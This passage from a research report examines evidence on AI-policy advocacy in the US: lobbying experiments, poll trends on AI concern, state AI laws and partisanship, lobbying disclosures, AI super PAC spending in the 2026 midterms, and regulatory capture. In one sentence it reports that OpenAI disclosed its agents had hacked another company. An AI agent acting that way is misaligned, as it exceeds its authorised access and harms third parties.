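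The study also had only one advocate and one staffer, so any difference in their results could be due to the individuals rather than their roles. The staffer had given the briefings in Zelizer's experiment a year earlier, and Zelizer writes in his dissertation that he gave those himself. The successful briefer therefore seems to have been one of the researchers, and many of the legislators already knew him.

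Too few people tweeted for the education experiments to reveal much about small effects. The 2016 percentages represent three tweets in the informed group and six in the control group. The experiments also left out party leaders, and the 2018 experiment left out holders of important committee posts. In 2016, the lobbyist needed to be certain of reaching the leaders, so he could not assign them to a group at random. The experiments therefore cover the legislators who mattered less to him, on measures that others had already drafted. A lobbyist could have far more influence by helping a committee chair write a clause, which these experiments would not measure.

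Camp and colleagues also describe two experiments by other researchers. In one (Yan 2020), a call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other (Grose and colleagues 2022), lobbying legislative staff raised their legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 percentage points. The lobbying worked when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner, but not when they met in the capitol building. If both results hold up, the relationship between the people involved matters more than the quality of the briefing paper.

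### Public and private work by outcome

The next table orders these experiments by how close each outcome is to a change in the law. A dash means none of them measured that outcome.

| Outcome | Publishing and public pressure | Private contact | Tested on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | About 10 percent more Twitter discussion over six days (King and colleagues) | 28 to 34 percent more engagement with emails (Schiff and Schiff) | Private contact only |
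| Meeting | – | Senior officials available three to four times as often to known donors (Kalla and Broockman) | Neither |
| Stated position | Some evidence that constituents' calls help (Yan) | From no detectable effect to a rise of 12 points, depending on who supplies the information and where | Neither |
| Vote | – | Fewer votes for a bill that briefings criticised (Zelizer) | Neither |

Seven of the eight combinations of route and outcome have no field experiment on AI, and the experiment in the eighth concerns AI policy in general, not the risk of catastrophe. The first row does not show which route gets more attention, because King and colleagues counted posts by the public while Schiff and Schiff counted responses from legislators' offices. The press experiments did not measure whether any lawmakers noticed the articles.

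Private contact has more evidence behind it partly because it is easier to randomise. A lobbyist can brief one legislator and leave out the next, but a national newspaper reaches both. Constituents' calls, the closest test here of public pressure on lawmakers, did better than the interest group's own call. This somewhat supports Kollman's view that lawmakers respond to signs of how much voters care. It also suggests that a public campaign may do most good when it gets constituents to contact their own representative.

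The veterans' advocate got nearly every meeting he wanted, but the meetings produced no detectable increase in support. A count of meetings, such as ControlAI's tally of its briefings for lawmakers, is therefore weak evidence of influence on their positions. Effects on votes are even harder to study. In another of Zelizer's experiments, a caucus of first-term legislators discussed randomly chosen bills. The discussions increased both cosponsorship and votes in favour, most of all among legislators from the party opposite the sponsor's, but so many legislators would have voted for the bills anyway that the discussions could add few votes.

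Congress probably has too few members for an experiment on a single AI bill to detect an effect the size of the one in Zelizer's study. If 10 percent of members would cosponsor the bill without a briefing and 15 percent with one, as in that study, researchers would need about 680 members in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and Congress has 535 in total. They could brief each member on several AI bills, as Zelizer did with veterans' bills, or work in the state legislatures, which have more than 7,300 members but rarely consider the same bill.

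## Press coverage, opinion polls and political attention over time

Where experiments on Congress are impractical, researchers can track what its members say each week and compare it with newspaper coverage and voter polls. These time series cover years of real advocacy across a whole country, and they can show whether political attention usually rises before or after public attention. They are much worse at showing why either rose, because incidents, new AI models and public warnings tend to happen around the same time.

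Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults over four days ending on 20 September 2026. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August. This rise may be sampling error, because the margin of error for the change is nearly 4 points if August's poll was about as large. Earlier in September, a researcher had publicly left Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and major AI companies had called for slower development. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked another company. If the rise is real, either the warnings or the hack could explain it.

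Public concern about AI can also cause press coverage. Editors are more likely to accept an article on AI when readers already want one, so articles will appear around peaks of concern that would have happened anyway. King and colleagues solved this problem by tossing a coin to choose the week of publication, but nobody chooses the date of an open letter at random.

### Public discussion and posts by members of Congress

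Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether public discussion of AI comes before discussion in Congress. He collected 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to identify three frames, more than one of which could appear in the same post: innovation (AI as a source of economic growth), ethics (concerns such as bias, privacy and human rights) and competition (mainly with China).

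Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how often members of Congress will post about AI this week. She can start from how often they posted recently. Schiff's method asks whether she would do better if she also knew how much the public had posted. In simplified form:

Congress this week = a + b × Congress last week + c × public last week + d × New York Times last week + error

If c is zero, past public attention doesn't improve the forecast. If c is positive, public attention tends to come first, though it may not be the cause. Schiff used data from the previous two weeks and estimated similar equations for the public and the newspaper, a method called vector autoregression. Public discussion accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, but Congress's attention did not account for a similar share of the variation in public discussion.

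He also compared the series within the same week, which gives figures that are easier to interpret. The table shows how many more posts members of Congress wrote when public posts or newspaper articles rose by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an ordinary week and a busy one.

| Frame | Usual posts by Congress per week | Extra posts when the public posts more | Extra posts when the New York Times publishes more |
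|---|---|---|---|
| All AI posts | 6.66 | +1.49 (22%) | +0.87 (13%) |
| Innovation | 2.28 | +0.46 (20%) | +0.41 (18%) |
| Ethics | 1.98 | +0.26 (13%, not significant) | +0.27 (14%, not significant) |
| Competition | 0.81 | +0.03 (4%, not significant) | +0.03 (4%, not significant) |

An increase of 22 percent sounds large, but it amounts to one and a half extra posts a week from the whole of Congress.

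Schiff concludes that public discussion influences Congress when it concerns AI in general or its economic effects, but not when it concerns ethics. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because the estimates for innovation and ethics differ by 0.20 posts a week, with a margin of error of about 0.5 if they are independent. The public may also have influenced Congress on ethics, but by too little to detect in such sparse data. Schiff acknowledges that some of the ethics results are close to statistically significant.

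The same-week figures are also of little use for telling whether the public or Congress moves first. Schiff notes that a busy week in Congress goes with only 2.4 percent more public posts, but that is about 750 posts on top of the public's 31,322 a week. The p-values for the two directions are almost the same (0.002 and 0.003), and in a simple regression they would be identical because both would test the same correlation. The percentages for the two directions probably differ mainly because Congress's small weekly totals vary more, relative to their average, than the public's large ones. The evidence that the public moves first therefore has to come from the forecasting equations.

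Even those leave out what Schiff calls focusing events, such as a scandal over facial recognition. If people post about the scandal at once and members of Congress wait a week while their staff draft a response, public attention will come before congressional attention without having caused it.

People who use the hashtag #AI are also not typical voters. Schiff cites a 2019 study by Barberá and colleagues, which found that the general public did not lead Congress across 100 policy topics, though more attentive groups had a modest influence. The hashtag's users probably resemble these attentive groups.

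The share of Congress's AI posts that mentioned ethics grew from almost nothing to about half over the three years, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8. Somebody other than the hashtag's users seems to have interested Congress in the subject, possibly academics, journalists or campaign groups. Some of them would have worked in private, and that work would not appear in Twitter data.

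Schiff's data end three years before ChatGPT's release, and he did not treat extinction as a separate frame. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites later figures, which show that AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, a 440 percent increase on the year before. However, the state laws that passed dealt with matters such as privacy, pornography and government use of AI, so the number of bills could rise without any legislator addressing the risk of extinction. A researcher could measure attention to that risk by counting words such as "superintelligence" in speeches and newspapers, but would also have to read the passages, since politicians who mention extinction may mean the extinction of animal species.

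### Concern about AI since 2022

Comparable opinion data on AI over long periods are rare because most surveys ask a question only once, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* Exceptions include questions from Pew Research Center (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), YouGov (2025) and the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The table gives the percentage of Americans who chose each answer.

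| Answer | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | 46 | 36 | 37 in March, 43 in June | – |
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete, among workers (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | 24 | – | 21 | 30 |

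Pew's figure rose by 14 points between December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and August 2023. During those eight months, millions of people tried the technology, OpenAI released GPT-4, and scientists and executives signed open letters about the dangers. Any of these could have raised concern. Over the next three years, AI improved greatly and the warnings continued, but Pew's figure hardly changed.

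The later warnings may still have had an effect, since concern might have fallen without them. Although the total held steady, concern changed considerably in some age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026, but fell from 59 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64.

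YouGov's question is closer to what advocates warn about. In its poll of 20,810 adults, 46 percent were concerned, with 19 percent very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. By late 2024, the total had fallen to 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs. The effect of warnings may have worn off, as about half of the effect of the op-eds did within 10 days. People may also have become less afraid because they had used chatbots for two years without a catastrophe. The later rise from 37 to 43 percent is only about as large as the margin of error for such a change.

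Fear of job losses may explain more of the recent increase in concern about AI than fear of extinction does. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026, and from 61 to 73 percent among adults under 30. Gallup found that 47 percent of the same age group thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 27 percent in 2024.

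Answers to different poll questions can't be combined into a trend. In March 2026, 80 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, well above Pew's 52 percent, because Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement. Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent were concerned in September about a potential threat to human survival. That is 30 points above YouGov's 43 percent from 15 months earlier, but much of the difference might come from the change of question and pollster. Even the same pollster can get very different levels in one year. YouGov found 46 percent of adults concerned in 2023, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that YouGov also ran that year's poll in which 70 percent of voters called the risk of extinction a global priority.

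### Support for regulation, and how much it matters to voters

Hatz and colleagues asked elected officials in American towns, townships and counties the same questions in spring 2022 and again in May and June 2023, with just over 500 people answering each time. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. The share who thought AI's overall impact would be negative over the rest of the century rose from 35 to 55 percent. The researchers think ChatGPT is the likely reason, but say they can't rule out other influences. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction also came out in May 2023, and the survey can't separate its effect from ChatGPT's.

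The officials' answers suggest an opening for private briefings. Fifty-two percent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30 percent felt well enough informed.

Public support depends heavily on what the pollster proposes. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a poll by the research firm Public First for Politico in which only 48 percent favoured a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. An organisation that quotes the 86 percent as support for a halt misuses the figure.

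People may agree with a proposal simply because the pollster has given them no reason to disagree. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, instead asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented rules that differed at random, for example in whether they gave priority to safety or innovation. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a rule if it put safety first. This is better evidence of a real preference than agreement with a single statement, but it doesn't show whether that preference would affect anyone's vote.

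A poll for the magazine The Argument comes closer to measuring salience. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. One quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 percent who did both.

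| | AI is a top-two issue | AI is not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Does not say it is likely | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7 percent of voters who expected extinction made AI a top issue (2 out of 27), compared with about 5 percent of everyone else (4 out of 73), and the difference may be due to rounding. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have had almost no effect on how much weight voters gave it. Most voters who made AI a top issue didn't expect extinction, so they presumably had other reasons. In Kollman's terms, these figures would show a politician that many voters agree with the warnings, but not that they will act on them.

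The Argument ran its poll in May and June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach and the September warnings, so AI may have become more important to voters since. By September, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown, though people often follow news that doesn't affect their vote. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, feared that only a crisis would make voters care more. Jain compared AI to abortion, an issue on which polls taken before Roe v. Wade was overturned did not show how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans.

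### How AI became a party issue in the states

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff tried to find when legislators from different parties start to disagree about AI. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied AI laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022. Only about 2 percent of the legislators they approached responded, and Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

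At that time, the parties largely agreed that AI was a problem. About 65 percent of legislators wanted to start regulating immediately, with no significant difference by party, and 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. But they disagreed about solutions, with two-thirds of Democrats preferring formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. They also disagreed on AI questions tied to older partisan disputes. For example, 51 percent of Democrats but only 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits.

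| State and year | What the law did | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software that assesses defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell applicants, and get their consent, before AI reviewed interview videos | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made some employers that used AI in hiring report applicants' race | Some Republicans against |
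| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing systems for discrimination | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools | Republicans divided |

Idaho's bill began as a measure against racial bias and would have required proof that the software was free of it. Opponents denied that the bias existed. The Republican sponsor and his allies then argued that nobody should be judged by secret software. The legislature dropped the requirement on bias, and the bill passed with no votes against it, becoming one of the first American laws on AI. The American Bail Coalition, whose members insure bail bonds, was central to drafting and amending it. The coalition had a business motive, because the software could let more defendants go free without bail.

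Jacobson and colleagues conclude that bipartisan laws were easier to pass when advocates presented AI as a new problem than when they connected it to an old one such as racial inequality. They use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing which established policy area to attach AI to. They also warn that early agreement on mild rules may have been shallow, since Democrats could accept disclosure as a step towards stronger laws and Republicans could accept it as a way to avoid them.

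These few laws all passed, so they cannot show how often party conflict stops a bill. None concerned extinction or loss of control, and the researchers did not test the effect of public campaigns.

### Which messengers people listen to

Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important they were to listen to on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, and were more willing to hear from the public. Democrats gave more weight to the federal government, international bodies and academics. But both parties ranked academics and think tanks second on average on AI's ethical and social effects, and third on security and economic competition. An organisation that needs votes from both parties is therefore probably safer sending a university scientist than a company executive.

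The two Colorado laws fit this advice. The insurance bill split the parties, and no academics testified on it. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, which won some Republican votes. But the bills also faced different opponents. Ten insurance associations testified against the insurance bill or asked for major changes, while only a security trade association and Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience, opposed the facial recognition bill. The insurers might have kept Republicans united against the insurance bill even if academics had testified for it.

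Company heads start with little public trust. Gallup found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2026. Republicans trusted them most, at 35 percent, down from 41 percent a year earlier. Gallup asked about using AI, not about telling the truth about it. Some people who distrust a company may still believe an executive who admits that its product is dangerous, though the conservatives in Engagious' focus groups did not seem to.

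*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a 2023 survey of Americans, people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions on AI. The people most likely to believe an AI executive may therefore be the least willing to support the laws he asks for. People who trusted the government were more likely to support restrictions, but Lundgren and Tallberg found no such link across the seven countries they studied. The results may differ because Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI needed regulation at all, while Bullock's team asked about slowing or banning AI.

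### Do public warnings divide the parties?

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the best evidence for the fear that public campaigns polarise opinion on AI. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent.

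Conservatives' concern did not change, while liberals' concern rose by 19 points. Public advocacy might have persuaded only liberals, but the presidency also changed hands during this period. Donald Trump favours fast development, and Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to follow their own party's leaders on polarised issues. Liberals may have become more worried partly because a president they oppose promotes the technology. Two measurements three years apart are not enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

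Other polls show smaller divisions. In a Pew survey from June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. If Democrats' concern kept rising faster, the two parties may have been level only briefly before Democrats became the more concerned.

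In the Public First poll of September 2026, 61 percent of people who had voted for the right in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 72 percent of those who had voted for the left. On the right, 44 percent wanted a pause in development and 40 percent did not. On the left, 58 percent wanted one and 28 percent did not. In the model of one vote, these margins would make v 0.30 for a Democrat and 0.04 for a Republican. A campaign that raised salience from 0.5 to 1 would add 0.15 to the Democrat's total but only 0.02 to the Republican's, giving the Republican almost no reason to support a pause but no reason to oppose one either.

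Advocates can reply that keeping quiet would not have prevented political division over AI. Illinois and Colorado legislators split over AI bills in 2021, before ChatGPT and the best-known warnings about extinction, because the bills touched on race and the burden of regulation. Between 2022 and 2023, when public attention to AI surged, the gap between Republican and Democratic local officials in support for regulation halved, from 32 points to 16. Support rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats.

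The reply convincingly rebuts the idea that silence keeps an issue bipartisan, but it doesn't show that campaigns are harmless. A campaign could still deepen a division that would have appeared anyway, especially if it asks for something one party already dislikes. The state laws suggest that what a campaign asks for matters a great deal. Even a bill that only requires companies to report information can divide legislators, as the Illinois amendment did despite having no penalties. A charity that wants companies to report AI failures would probably keep more Republican support by arguing that nobody can see inside these systems than by arguing that the systems discriminate.

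## Lobbying records, campaign money and hidden influence

A private conversation with a senator's aide, unlike a published article, leaves at most a brief entry in a lobbying register, and governments differ in what that entry must include.

### What the registers record

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists file quarterly reports listing their total lobbying income or spending, the lobbyists' names, the bills and subjects they discussed, and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. They do not have to name the officials or say which side they took. For July to September 2026, Anthropic listed AI provisions in a child-safety bill and export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

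An employee counts as a lobbyist only if she makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 percent of her working time on lobbying, so a chief executive who sees a few senators a year usually doesn't appear by name in lobbying records. Committee testimony, written answers to an official's questions, and articles and speeches for the public do not count as lobbying contacts. These exemptions cover most public advocacy and some private advice. For example, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to engage with governments on AI policy, but the forum did not plan to lobby, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

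The EU Transparency Register covers more kinds of activity. Companies estimate their yearly lobbying costs within a range and list the EU laws they want to influence. Organisations that represent no commercial interest give their total budget and main funders instead, which makes a think tank's lobbying spending hard to compare with Meta's. The register also largely leaves out lobbying of national governments, whose ministers vote on EU law.

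Britain's register discloses the least of the three. Lobbying consultants list their clients every quarter, but not the subject they lobbied on, the official they contacted or the fee. Government departments separately publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with only a few words on the topic of each meeting.

### What AI companies spent in 2026

The table shows federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. The second-quarter figures come from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the other third-quarter figures come from Infobae.

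| Company | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 5.3 | Less than 5.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Nvidia | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| OpenAI | 1.20 | 1.53 |

The limit for Alphabet follows from Gold's report that no other Big Tech company spent as much as Meta. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives only $3.57 million for Google in the second quarter, probably because other parts of Alphabet file separately. Nvidia's figures are also not quite comparable with the others because the company uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes state lobbying and appeals to the public but fewer contacts with the executive branch.

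*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, although the three figures in the table add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, but these cannot explain why the total is larger than the sum of the three figures. POGO may have added reports from outside lobbying firms, which would count some money twice because a company's own total should already include what it pays them. Either way, spending grew quickly from the second quarter. The table implies a 31 percent rise, and POGO found 23 percent.

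Anthropic spent $5.64 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, and OpenAI spent $3.75 million. These totals add third-quarter spending to the half-year figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Anthropic reported spending at least $50,000 for the third quarter of 2023, the year it first registered to lobby.

The filings do not divide spending by subject, so nobody can tell how much of it concerned AI risk. Meta is also concerned about child-safety laws, and OpenAI also lobbied on copyright and cloud computing. The companies' aims differ too, and some favour more oversight. Many other businesses also lobby on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

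Spending by AI safety groups is harder to add up, because a charity and its sister organisation file separately and much of their work isn't legally lobbying. Counting people gives a rough comparison. Issue One found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, up from the 307 that Fortune (2026) reported for the first quarter. A 2025 head count put the number of AI governance advocates in the whole United States at the equivalent of about 56 full-time staff. The six companies' lobbyists also work on other subjects, and many have other clients, so the difference in effort is smaller than the difference between these counts.

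### Three researchers for every advocate

The director of the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, made that head count to argue that the field does too much research. He classified people by the job titles on organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, counting a "policy analyst" or "fellow" as a researcher and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He sorted managers by what their staff did, and left out government employees, most professors, and people who work on technical safety, recruitment or fundraising.

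This gave 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The next table shows how other choices would change the ratio.

| Change to the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Include 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Include 64 researchers at three groups he places in Britain | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
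| Include the Center for AI Policy's own 10 staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Treat a quarter of researchers' work as advocacy | 151.9 | 106.4 | 1.4 |

The quarter in the last row is invented, but it shows that the result depends mostly on how researchers spend their time. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, an analyst who hands a sympathetic aide a finished memo is doing what a good lobbyist does. The director replies that researchers spend little time with officials, get little practice at persuading them, and often just post a paper on a website. He assumed they spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals, which still leaves almost three researchers per advocate.

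The director compares researchers to surveyors, who are useful to a building crew of a thousand but wasted in a crew of two. That is a reasonable argument for having more advocates, but the ratio of researchers to advocates doesn't by itself show that the next advocate would achieve more than the next researcher. Officials might be ignoring the existing advocates because their proposals aren't ready. The director also had an interest in the conclusion, since his group had failed to get money from most of the field's large donors and expected to lay off its staff.

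Outsiders cannot easily check his classifications because he did not publish the names. He explains that many people in the field value discretion, and that some groups that seem to him to focus on catastrophic risk present themselves as ordinary think tanks with broad interests. He thinks this is a mistake even in practical terms, because officials who believe the presentation have no special reason to call such a group in an AI emergency, and may have reason to distrust it if they see through the presentation.

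### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

Companies and their executives can also try to influence elections by giving to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited money for or against candidates as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and favors light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

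Public First launched some months later to oppose it and support stronger safeguards. By September 2026, Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic did not allow its donations to be spent on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). This condition may make little difference, because donations that cover a group's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

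The table combines figures from Stan and from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary, June 2026 | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |
| Spending over the whole election cycle | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (its own figure) |
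| Candidates backed who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

A tracker run by the writer Molly White, which Stan cites, gives a lower total of $79 million for AI super PAC spending on House and Senate seats. Part of the difference is spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's race for governor.

An advocate for AI safety told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But by these figures, the network that wants more regulation seems to have outspent the other side in elections. A large part of that network's money came from an AI company, though, so it is hardly independent of the industry.

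Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's attack on Bores only replaced one supporter of regulation with another. NDTV Profit reports that the attack also mobilised AI safety advocates, and that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after objections from OpenAI's employees. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

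*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that after the primaries, both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Many of Leading the Future's 41 winners were in safe seats, so their victories are little evidence of its power to win elections. In the competitive race where it spent the most, two linked super PACs put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, but she lost. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". However, Democrats did well across the country, so she might have lost even without the industry's support.

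Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that opposes candidates backed by the AI industry, spent more than $1 million against two candidates who both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The same difficulty applies to its success.

The most likely reason to spend money on a candidate who will win anyway is access, which even ordinary donors got more easily in Kalla and Broockman's experiment. But access doesn't guarantee agreement. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported in Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed.

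Access to lawmakers is more useful for stopping a law than for passing one. A federal bill must pass both the House and the Senate, where it usually needs 60 of 100 votes. Opponents need only 41 senators, or one committee chair who never schedules a vote, while supporters have to succeed at every stage. If an AI company wants no law and a safety charity wants one, equal access to Congress will therefore help the company more.

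Election spending is easier to trace than informal advice because super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission, but a reported payment to a newly created company may not reveal who finally received the money. Bot Mutiny, summarising Sledge's analysis, says that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

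### Influence outside the records

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests over the public's. The experts worried that capture could lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too heavily. The table shows how many interviews identified each channel of influence.

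| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over researchers) | 10 |
| Information management (control over what regulators learn) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status (deference to prestigious people) | 7 |
| Media capture (influence over news coverage) | 7 |

Lobbying registers mainly cover part of the second row. The first and last rows also show that public advocacy can be a means of capture. For example, a company head's essay on extinction could distract officials from his company's current products, though readers can at least see the essay and answer it.

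These numbers measure how often experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changes policy. Seventeen people are also too few for the difference between 15 and 13 to mean anything. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes a study that used news articles about major AI events instead of interviews. It found 27 patterns of corporate capture, and influence over public discussion was among the most common. But news articles miss private influence that no reporter heard about, so the study cannot show whether public or private influence is more common.

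Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for AI research, stricter transparency and ethics rules, and better access for civil society. But outside experts can become a new channel of influence, depending on who pays them. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said the programme would shift attention from present harms to catastrophic risks, and might lead to rules that favoured AI companies with ties to the funder.

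Defenders of the programme replied that Congress badly needed technical staff, that Horizon did not select fellows to promote a policy, and that fellows worked for the offices that hosted them. That December, Politico reported that technology companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association, so safety philanthropists were not alone in paying for expertise in Congress.

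The reporting showed who paid for the fellows, but not that any fellow changed a bill. Their position still deserves scrutiny because their advice to senators counts as staff work, so it does not appear in the lobbying register. A fellow can be sincere and still have got the job because a funder thought her subject was important. An office that knows this can seek a second opinion.

Other forms of access are open only to the very powerful. Issue One notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen received seats on a White House advisory council on AI. Few charities could get such a seat, however good their analysis. Issue One also says that Meta worked privately to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have protected the industry from all claims over child safety and privacy. If that is right, the clause could have ended thousands of lawsuits,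 and it would have been hard for a company to defend in a newspaper.

Meta has 86 lobbyists to follow a bill through its drafts, while a small charity may learn of a clause only after a committee has agreed to it. If the charity finds out in time, publishing the clause may be more effective than asking for another meeting, as Schattschneider's theory would suggest. The charity's own private advice also needs checking. It can publish the briefings it gives to aides, along with the names of its funders, so that people outside those meetings can find mistakes.

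## What advocacy organisations report about their own work

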